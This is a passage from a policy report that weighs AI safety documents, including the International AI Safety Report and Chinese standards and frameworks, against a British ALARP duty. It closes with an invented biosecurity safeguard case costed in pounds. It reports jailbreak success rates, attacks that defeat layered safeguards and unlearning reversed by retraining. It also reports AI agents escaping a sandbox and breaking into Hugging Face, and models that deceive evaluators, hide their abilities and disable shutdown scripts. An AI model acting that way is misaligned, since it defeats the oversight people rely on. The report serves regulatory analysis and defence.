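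### Four groups of methods

Bengio and colleagues sort the methods of risk management into four groups, and they record weaknesses as well as uses.

| Group | Purpose | Examples | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Find and describe risks | Threat modelling, forecasting, bug bounties | Nobody can yet observe or fully understand many of the risks |
| Analysis and evaluation | Estimate a risk and compare it with set criteria | Benchmarks, red-teaming, audits, safety cases | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
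| Mitigation | Reduce the risk | Access controls, staged release, commitments to add safeguards at a threshold | No established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable |
| Governance | Connect risk work to the organisation's decisions and duties | Incident reports, risk registers, whistleblower protection | Most initiatives are still voluntary |

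The grouping resembles the cycle in the EU Code and in general risk standards. The notes on each method would be more useful to a regulator. They draw on a list of more than 1,400 references and often record whether developers use a method, as well as who proposed it.

### Layered safeguards

Since every known safeguard has flaws, Bengio and colleagues recommend combining several layers of them, an approach called defence in depth. They compare it to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk even though none works every time. A developer might combine a model trained to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. Others can add layers outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

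Layered safeguards help less against an attacker who prepares for them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers at once. Neither document specifies how many layers a developer needs or how strong each must be, but RAND's security levels do set a number of layers for each class of attacker.

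### What the evidence shows about two safeguards

The February edition describes the strengths and limits of 17 kinds of technical safeguard. Most of its assessments are qualitative, but it gives some useful figures on resistance to attack and on filtering training data.

In a prompt injection attack, somebody words an input to get round a model's safeguards. Developers' own tests show that such attacks have become less successful over time, but Bengio and colleagues report that an attacker with ten tries still succeeds about half the time. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public.

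Results like these depend heavily on how many tries the tester allows. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a 50 per cent success rate over ten tries would mean about 7 per cent for a single try and 97 per cent over 50. A developer could then truthfully describe the same safeguard as stopping 93 per cent of attacks or as failing against half of attackers who get ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the reported rate would still depend on the number of tries.

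The other figure concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training, but the November update cites research that reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the data before training can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards.

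That finding should interest HSE, which prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it. But training datasets are huge, filters make mistakes, and a model may lose useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Filtering also seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour.

### A description, with little evidence of effectiveness

The International AI Safety Report calls its discussion of risk management "descriptive" and leaves policy recommendations out of scope. It finds that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because companies report few incidents and nobody monitors the results systematically. It also states that best practices for technical safeguards "are not yet established".

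A measure's appearance in the Safety Report shows that researchers or companies knew of it by the end of 2025, but not that any law requires it or that a developer who adopts it has done enough.

Measures also differ in whether they were available. Almost every leading developer uses adversarial training, which means attacking a model and then training it to resist. Few use mathematical proofs of safety, which do not yet work on large models. Both might belong to the "state of the art" as the EU Code defines it, the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice, but only adversarial training is clearly practicable today.

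The International AI Safety Report gives direct advice at least once. In discussing open weights, it states that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and that extra tests are needed because others can remove the safeguards. A regulator could quote that sentence as advice but would find few others like it.

### Answering a developer who says a measure was unknown

Suppose Britain had an ALARP duty for frontier developers. A company publishes a model's weights in summer 2026, and a criminal group retrains the model to help it grow a pathogen. The company tells the court that nobody knew how to make an open model resist retraining.

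The Safety Report would be strong evidence against that defence because it publicly discussed filtering, with references, months before the release. If the company was one of the reviewers, its staff could have read the passage in draft. The company would also bear the burden of proof under section 40 of the 1974 Act.

Under English negligence law, an employer must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. The judge in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* set out this duty in 1968, in a case about a worker who died of cancer after years of contact with oil. The International AI Safety Report, a free research summary that 29 governments helped to review, makes it hard for a frontier developer to claim that keeping up with the research was too difficult.

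The state of the art also includes the weaknesses that the International AI Safety Report records, so a company that relied only on training its model to refuse could not claim in 2026 that it had not expected a jailbreak.

The company would have a better defence if it accepted that it knew about filtering and argued that the cost of filtering its data would have been grossly disproportionate. The Safety Report would support part of that argument because it lists the drawbacks of filtering. However, it does not estimate what filtering costs a developer or how many attacks it would prevent, so the court would need other evidence on those points.

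### Why it is a poor benchmark for adequacy

OpenAI was already running its agents in a restricted test environment when they escaped in the summer of 2026, so it could not have claimed ignorance of containment. In February, the International AI Safety Report had described such "sandboxing" as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. It did not specify what a sandbox must withstand, how often to test it, or who should monitor it. OpenAI could cite the passage to show that it used a recognised measure, and its critics could cite it to show that OpenAI should have used that measure properly.

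The figures are no better as a standard. The failure rate of about half describes what companies had achieved by August 2025, and nobody has argued that it is tolerable. A developer whose safeguards fail against 40 per cent of attackers with ten tries might point out that this is better than half, but 40 per cent might still be terrible for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, even if it might not matter for one that at worst writes something rude.

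HSE's conditions for good practice lead to the same conclusion. The Safety Report is useful on technical feasibility and on how much control some measures achieve, but it does not weigh sacrifice against benefit or specify a practice clearly enough for an inspector to check. It is also not guidance, so it does not fit any of HSE's six sources of good practice.

### How regulators use a scientific assessment: diesel exhaust

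Other regulators keep the assessment of evidence separate from the decision about what to require. In 2012 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified diesel engine exhaust as a cause of cancer in humans. After that, an employer who ran diesel forklifts in a closed warehouse could hardly claim the danger was unknown.

The classification did not give the employer an exposure limit, because IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer, not how much exposure is acceptable. The EU later set a workplace limit of 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre of air, measured as elemental carbon, which took effect for most workplaces in 2023. Britain, by then no longer bound by EU rules, had the same scientific evidence but did not adopt the limit.

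Frontier AI has something like the classification but no equivalent of the limit. A limit is also harder to set for AI, because the strength of a filter depends on who attacks it, whereas an inspector can measure the carbon in a warehouse in a day.

### Independence and breadth

The International AI Safety Report is among the most independent of the documents considered so far. Its writers had full discretion, and neither governments nor companies could veto a finding. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives them a chance to soften the wording, but it also makes the result hard for them to disown afterwards. The AI report's panel has a lighter role, which leaves the writers freer but gives the text less authority.

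The report has ties to the UK government and to AI developers. Britain commissioned the work, and the AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat, which the UK government has said it will provide until the project finds a long-term international home. Some of the evidence, including the attack rates, comes from developers, although the reference list marks company sources with an asterisk.

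The contributors also overlap with those of other candidate documents. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, a member of the writing group worked on the Berkeley profile, and one chapter lead works at SaferAI, which scored the companies' frameworks. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but a regulator should not treat agreement between these documents as fully independent confirmation.

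Bengio is also a campaigner. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he said that AI companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. A developer's lawyer would probably cite that speech in court against the Safety Report. The other side would reply that the report is much more cautious than the speech, and that the developer's own staff may have reviewed it.

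### The yearly cycle

The report's age is a bigger problem. Bengio (2025) wrote in the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The February 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so by December 2026 its evidence is at least a year old.

The discussion of loss of control is the most outdated part of the International AI Safety Report. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's own scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026),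 and followed it in September with a brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

The press release for that brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for losing control: the system has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system. The UN panel defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, so the two documents do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer who cited the February edition in October to justify light monitoring of its agents would have been relying on superseded science.

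The delay matters less for establishing what a developer knew. A measure that was public in February was still public in the summer, and a fixed date helps a court establish what the developer could have weighed in advance, as *Edwards* requires. But a year is too long for judging whether a safeguard is adequate, because a filter that worked in 2025 may fail against the attacks of 2026.

### Restraint on policy

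The report's refusal to give policy advice has a similar mixed effect. It probably helps keep countries as different as China, India and the United Kingdom on one panel, and it makes the findings harder to dismiss as lobbying. But it means the report leaves out the judgement a regulator most needs, which is how much protection is enough.

A British regulator could ask the AI Security Institute for that judgement in a separate document, updated every few months. For each safeguard in the Safety Report, the document would state whether it is practicable now, for which models, and what test it should pass. The Institute would have to keep this work separate from the secretariat's, or other governments might start to see the Safety Report as a draft of British rules.

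## Chinese frameworks, standards and commitments

The International AI Safety Report deliberately leaves open how much protection is enough, but a Chinese national standard sets numerical requirements for chatbots. It specifies how many test questions a provider must have, how often to renew them, and what share of the model's answers must be acceptable. However, it mostly covers what a chatbot may say, and the Chinese documents on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are much less precise.

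### From binding rules to private proposals

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to most public chatbots. The Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have applied to an internal evaluation like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

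National standards contain the detail. The main one for chatbots is GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published version 2.0 in September 2025 and replaced it a year later, on 14 September, with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

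In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a Chinese industry alliance's voluntary AI Safety Commitments. They promised safety teams, red-teaming and more transparency, but set no thresholds at which they would stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a newer text, also voluntary, that calls for signatories to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", possibly a reference to catastrophic misuse.

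The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework focuses more on catastrophic risks than the other Chinese documents in this section, but it has the least authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. They offer it as a model for developers, and no company has to follow it.

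### How the national standard tests a chatbot

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, harm to people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An appendix sets out the material a provider needs for testing.

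| Material | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or topic | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test the model's output | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as China's political system, history, gender or health | Monthly |

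At least 90 per cent of the sampled output must contain none of the 31 risks. A provider must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images, and 96 per cent must pass. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent must pass. A provider must meet both of these pass rates to comply.

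The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. It is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that gives refusal rates. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

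The standard matters most when a provider files a new service. The provider assesses the model itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the report to the local CAC office with supporting material such as the keyword list and test questions. Officials can also test the model. A company that builds an app on a model already on file has a simpler registration process. Because a provider needs the filing before it can launch, it has a strong reason to follow a standard that is only "recommended". By contrast, a British company can usually open a workplace without anyone first checking it against an ACOP.

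Enforcement after launch is less certain. The provider itself reassesses the model after an important update. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, has doubts about how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they change their models.

### Exact numbers for the wrong risks

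The Chinese standard is far more specific than the EU Code's "sufficiently robust". Two assessors with the same sample of answers could count the failures and usually agree. But the standard's list of risks does not mention biological weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. An assessor might classify a request for nerve-agent instructions as a risk to national security or health, but the provider does not have to write any questions about it. The national standard's requirements also leave out a passage in the 2024 document that told providers to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons.

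A regulator could not fix this just by adding a 32nd risk. Suppose a provider wrote 50 questions about biological weapons for a bank of 2,000, and its model gave dangerous answers to all 50. The model would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still reach 90 per cent. Averaging across risks is tolerable for rude or biased answers, where each failure does limited harm, but not where one failure could kill thousands of people. The provider also writes its own questions, and easier questions produce a higher score.

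The paired refusal banks are more useful. Both hypothetical biological filters from the discussion of the EU Code would meet the Chinese thresholds of 95 and 5 per cent, which are probably far too lenient for pathogens. Still, a British regulator could keep the two banks, write biology questions for each, and set its own thresholds.

### Loss of control and misuse in the governance framework

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Version 2.0 also listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer,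 2025) reports that the Chinese experts behind this version were increasingly concerned about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Version 3.0 treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. TC260 describes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve a test score. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face months earlier. The new version also grades risks by where people use a system, how advanced it is and how widely they use it, and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

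Version 3.0 warns that attackers can now direct complex cyberattacks in ordinary language. It also compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them.

Neither version is binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Ordinary HSE guidance has a similar status, but following it is normally enough to comply with the law, and Wen does not claim this for the framework.

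Chinese officials acknowledge a gap in testing too. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (China National Radio, 2026), an article on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that safety guardrails urgently need regular professional testing. The numerical tests at filing have evidently not met that need.

### Red and yellow lines for catastrophic risks

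The Shanghai framework uses capability thresholds, as Western developers do, and arranges them in two stages. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching one. A model that has crossed no yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with standard precautions. The developer needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation once the model crosses a yellow line, and may have to restrict development or withhold the model if it crosses a red line.

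*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one of the biological red lines in the 2025 version: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with published tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. Two assessors would get the same score from these tests but could still disagree about whether that score meant lower barriers for a real attacker, just as they could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help in OpenAI's wording.

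Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and American models against its red and yellow lines. The first round, in July 2025, covered seven areas: cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The team could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and thought a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling.

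*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated the work in February. It covered five areas, with more complex cyberattack scenarios and new tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools. It did not cover biology or chemistry, although the first round had reached no verdict on them.

The results are useful because the same team applied the same lines to competing models, whereas Western developers usually test their own. But the laboratory also builds models, so it has a stake in the results. The cyber result is badly out of date because OpenAI's models have since beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

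### When the developer publishes the weights

Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Once the weights are public, the developer loses identity checks, filters on its own service and oversight of who deploys the model, which are among the usual safeguards in the yellow zone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, adapts the Shanghai framework to this problem.

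Their green zone is stricter than the original. A developer may publish the weights only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously retrained the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering the model through its own servers while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

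Developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make from the weights, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. They should retest the affected parts after any material change to training, tools or the form of release.

An auditor could check whether the developer had attempted malicious retraining and what it found, which makes the document more specific than Partnership on AI's advice to wait for "adequate" safeguards. The release decision is still open to dispute because it rests on what Tse and colleagues call a "holistic judgment", for which they give no figures. They combine the setting, the likely attackers and the model's capabilities, then weigh all three against society's ability to withstand the harm. One assessor might consider a country's screening of DNA orders good enough to allow a release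 that another would stop.

They also leave out loss of control, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it a greater risk than a proprietary release does. Publishing weights may not make models misbehave more often, but a developer can shut down a misbehaving model only if it runs on the developer's own servers.

### What Chinese developers disclose

In August 2026, Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings before widening access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, which does not show how demanding the evaluations were. Still, it suggests that staged release is practicable for a company whose business depends on open models, which would matter in an ALARP argument.

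In a safety assessment published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It rated the service more highly when its separate risk-control system was running. People who download R1 get only the built-in safety unless they add their own controls. Tse and colleagues use the R1 release to show that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more practical to misuse.

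Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, none of them from these three companies. Z.AI has now helped write a framework, but it gives general advice to developers and contains no commitments about Z.AI's own models that an auditor could hold the company to.

The Future of Life Institute's independent index of December 2025 gave low grades to the Chinese developers Z.AI (D), DeepSeek (D) and Alibaba Cloud (D-minus), while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C-plus. Meta and xAI also got a D, so weak disclosure is not unique to China. These grades predate the staged release of GLM-5.3. The institute has since published a newer edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

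### Could a British or European assessor use these sources?

Translation is a manageable problem. CSET published an English version of the national standard in May 2026, and TC260 issues its framework in both languages. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, published *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The national standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translation mostly uses "safety". A regulator that copied the text into an approved code would have to settle the meaning in each clause, because a defendant's case might depend on it.

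State control of the drafting is harder to deal with. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice for version 3.0, states that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. About 40 organisations drafted the national standard, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and developers such as Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The developers therefore helped write the tests they have to pass. The government's political aims also affect the content. The standard counts harming the "national image" as a safety failure, and the framework lists other countries' export controls among the risks of AI. A British or EU regulator would have to leave those parts out.

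If rival governments and industries arrive at the same safeguard independently, a developer will struggle to dismiss it as one side's politics or commercial interest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written mainly in China, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the means to shut a system down. The UK catalogue and the EU Code contain much the same advice.

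The agreement is not fully independent. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out the yellow line before the Shanghai framework existed, and presented the line as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. A Cambridge researcher co-led the World Internet Conference report, and people from BSI and SaferAI contributed to it. Influence also runs the other way, since a member of Concordia AI contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues.

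Filtering training data is a better example, because China adopted it for its own reasons. The national standard requires providers to filter all their training data, mainly to remove content that is illegal in China, while Western researchers have studied filtering as a defence against biological misuse. A developer that called filtering grossly disproportionate would have to explain why Chinese companies must do it for 29 kinds of content. It might be able to, because dangerous biology is harder to separate from useful science than pornography is from ordinary text. The Chinese standard also lets data pass when up to 4 per cent of the manually checked items are bad, which could be far too many if they included instructions for growing a pathogen.

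## One safeguard decision judged against all ten sources

This section uses an invented case. A developer has built a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It plans to offer the model only through its own service and keep the weights private. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and one filter checks what users type and what the model writes. When staff tried 1,000 attacks on these safeguards, 40 got through.

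Staff have proposed four further measures:

1. A second filter, built separately from the first.
2. Adversarial testing by outsiders before release.
3. Identity checks for users who want advanced help with biology.
4. A process for fixing newly discovered weaknesses quickly.

Suppose Parliament has placed frontier developers under an ALARP duty, but the new regulator has not yet recognised any good practice. A developer consults the ten sources to find out which measures it must adopt.

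### What the sources contain on each measure

The table shows whether each source names a measure and sets a level for it, and who judges the result. The EU Code entries come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Source | Second filter | Outside testing | Identity checks | Fast fixes | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Filtering named; "sufficiently robust" | Required in most cases; no pass mark | Vetted access named; no level | Bounties and disclosure named; no repair deadline | Developer, then the AI Office |
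| UK catalogue | Named if it adds enough; no level | Named; "sufficient time" | Named, in tiers; no level | Named; no deadline | Developer |
| NIST and AISI guidance | Filters named, but not a second; no level | Named; testers should match the attacker, no pass mark | Access limits named; no level | Response process named; no deadline | Developer, with outside criticism under AISI's steps |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Testing in general; developer sets criteria | Not named | Correction in general; no deadline | Developer, then a certifier |
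| RAND's security levels | Not named | Named for theft only | Staff access only | Software updates only | No official judge |
| Frontier Model Forum | Layers described; no level | "Where appropriate"; no level | Optional; no level | Ratings for cyber jailbreaks; no deadline | Developer |
| Developers' frameworks | Anthropic has a minimum for filters | Conditional; no pass mark | Anthropic controls exemptions; no level | Anthropic searches for jailbreaks; no common deadline | Company leaders |
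| Civil-society and university guidance | Filters listed; no level | Red teams and audits named; no level | Restricted access named; no level | Monitoring and incident reports named; no deadline | Developer |
| International AI Safety Report | Layers described; no number | Described; no level | Access controls described; no level | Bug bounties described; no deadline | Nobody |
| Chinese documents | Pass marks for output, none for biology | Provider may hire testers; no level for biology | Named in the Shanghai framework; no level | Test questions renewed monthly; no repair deadline | Provider, then the regulator for public chatbots |

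Most of the sources name most of the measures in some form, so the developer could hardly claim ignorance of them. But none sets a level of protection against biological misuse that a regulator could apply to every company. Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers comes closest, but other developers cannot easily test their filters against Anthropic's old product.

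In eight of the ten rows, the developer is the first to judge its own safeguards. A public authority then reviews that judgement only in the EU and China.

### Reviewing the scenarios

The first of HSE's five steps for high hazards is to review the accident scenarios and the arrangements for prevention, control and mitigation. The documents largely settle how to do this. The EU Code requires scenarios for each risk, and NIST's threat profiles specify what a good scenario contains. Here, the attacker might be a trained biologist who splits a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking questions.

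NIST also has useful advice on measuring the model's uplift. Participants can work on a harmless virus that presents similar technical problems, and the developer should look closely at the best performers as well as the average. If the model barely helps 95 of 100 participants but enables the other five to complete the procedure, the average will be falsely reassuring.

The documents do not establish how likely an attack is. NIST acknowledges that the limited history of chemical and biological attacks makes a baseline hard to estimate. That difficulty matters a great deal at the fifth step.

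The review would also expose a weakness in the existing safeguards. Refusal training and the filter are both designed to prevent a harmful answer, but neither limits the damage once somebody has one. Of the four proposals, only the fixing process helps at that stage, by stopping the next attacker from using the same method.

### Finding and following the relevant practice

The second step is to identify relevant good practice. Strictly, there is none, because no regulator has recognised any. If the developer treats the ten sources as candidates, it can set aside RAND's levels, which concern theft, and the Chinese chatbot standard, which has no biology questions. ISO/IEC 42001 helps only with records and responsibilities. The others are relevant, though the International AI Safety Report is useful only as evidence.

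The third step is to follow that practice as far as it applies. The answer differs for each measure.

The documents come closest to settling the question of **outside testing**. The European Commission's Code requires independent evaluators in most cases, and this developer would struggle to use the exemption for models similar to or safer than one already assessed. To qualify, its model would have to score no higher than the earlier one on tests of both general and biological ability, apart from minor gains that added no material risk. There could also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk had materially increased.

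The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field. It also ties the depth of safeguard testing to how much the release decision depends on those safeguards. In this case the decision depends on them almost entirely, so a brief test would not be enough.

If a British regulator recognised these provisions, the developer would have to hire outside testers. But if the testers got 60 of 1,000 attacks through, when the developer's own staff had managed only 40, no document would settle whether the developer may still release the model.

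**Identity checks** have fairly broad support, and the UK Government's catalogue gives the most detail. It suggests stricter checks for models with more dangerous capabilities, and looser filters only for verified users in established companies, non-profits and universities. Checks also make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Users should be able to appeal, and the developer should weigh the loss of privacy.

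It is less clear what proof is enough. A passport shows who a person is, but not whether they have a good reason to ask about viruses. A retired virologist has the expertise but no employer to vouch for them, while a first-year student may have a university email address. Two companies could both follow the catalogue and still reach different decisions about each of these people.

**Fast fixes** appear in several documents, but none sets a deadline for repairs. The EU Code requires a developer to send the authorities an initial report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, but that deadline covers only the report. Developers face some indirect pressure to repair weaknesses, because they normally cannot make independent evaluators wait more than 30 business days to publish what they found after release. However, developers can ask for longer if publication would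 materially increase the risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify, so this pressure is weakest for the dangerous weaknesses that most need a quick repair.

A strict repair deadline might also be impossible to meet. The UK Government points out that, unlike with ordinary software, it can be unclear how to fix a weakness in a model. A regulator could instead set a deadline for containing the weakness, for example by switching off advanced biology help until the developer has a fix.

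**The second filter** is the least settled of the four. The UK catalogue recommends combining filtering methods if this "substantially increases efficacy". The developer can test this on the 40 attacks that got past its existing safeguards. Most assessors would call the improvement substantial if a new filter stopped 30 of them, but not if it stopped two, and they might disagree if it stopped 12.

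### Looking for anything else

At the fourth step, the developer asks whether other measures would reduce the risk further. The documents are useful here because they suggest measures such as filtering the training data, attempting to remove dangerous knowledge after training, and releasing the model to a small group first. The UK catalogue also describes a method in which the model produces several answers, another process scores them for harm, and the user sees only the least harmful one.

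HSE would probably ask about the training data first, because none of the four proposed measures eliminates the hazard. The filter is a technical control, while identity checks and fast fixes rely heavily on procedures. Outside testing reduces risk only once the developer acts on the results. A developer that adopted all four would still need to explain why it had not tried to build a model that knows less about dangerous subjects.

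HSE's 2003 guidance suggests that designers of new plant compare their plans with the safety levels that "best practice" designs have already achieved. The developer could likewise compare its biological filter with the strongest ones on the market. These would only be a guide, but they would be a better benchmark than the developer's own previous model.

### Calculating what the second filter is worth

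The last step is to decide which extra measures are reasonably practicable and adopt them. The documents leave the second filter open, so a cost-benefit analysis might help. HSE accepts such an analysis as part of an ALARP decision, but not as the sole argument or as a way to undermine good practice.

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to cause an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of one death a year. If the second filter stops 20 of the 40 attacks and so halves the chance of an outbreak, it prevents an average of half a death a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £1 million a year.

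The £2 million figure is close to the one the regulator uses. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. With that figure, the benefit would be about £1.13 million.

The next input is the disproportion factor, which expresses gross disproportion as a number. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft in which a pipeline operators' association summarises HSE's view, a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the factor.

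As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major-hazard sites, quotes advice that the judgement should reflect large numbers of people "being killed in one go". That supports a factor of 10 here, so the developer must spend up to £10 million a year on the filter.

Suppose the filter costs £15 million to build and £3 million a year to run. Over five years, that averages £6 million a year before discounting, so the developer must install it. If attackers make it useless after two years, the average rises to £10.5 million, just over the limit.

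The result depends even more on the chance of an outbreak:

| Yearly chance of the outbreak | Yearly benefit of the filter | Spending limit with a factor of 2 | Spending limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | £2 million | £10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | £20 million | £100 million |

With a factor of 10, a tenfold error in the probability moves the limit to £1 million or £100 million. The £6 million filter is optional at the lower limit and clearly compulsory at the higher one. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially if they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. Here the calculation cannot settle whether the filter is required, because nobody has good evidence for choosing one row over another.

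### Other doubts about the calculation

The assumption that the filter halves the risk is just as shaky. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) commented that NIST's draft did not address how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk, and recommended studies of how well safeguards work.

Such studies matter because attackers can try repeatedly. The second filter reduces the share of attacks that get through from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success without the second filter and an 87 per cent chance with it. The filter cuts that attacker's chance of success by only about 12 per cent. If all the danger came from attackers this persistent, the spending limit would fall from £10 million to about £2.4 million.

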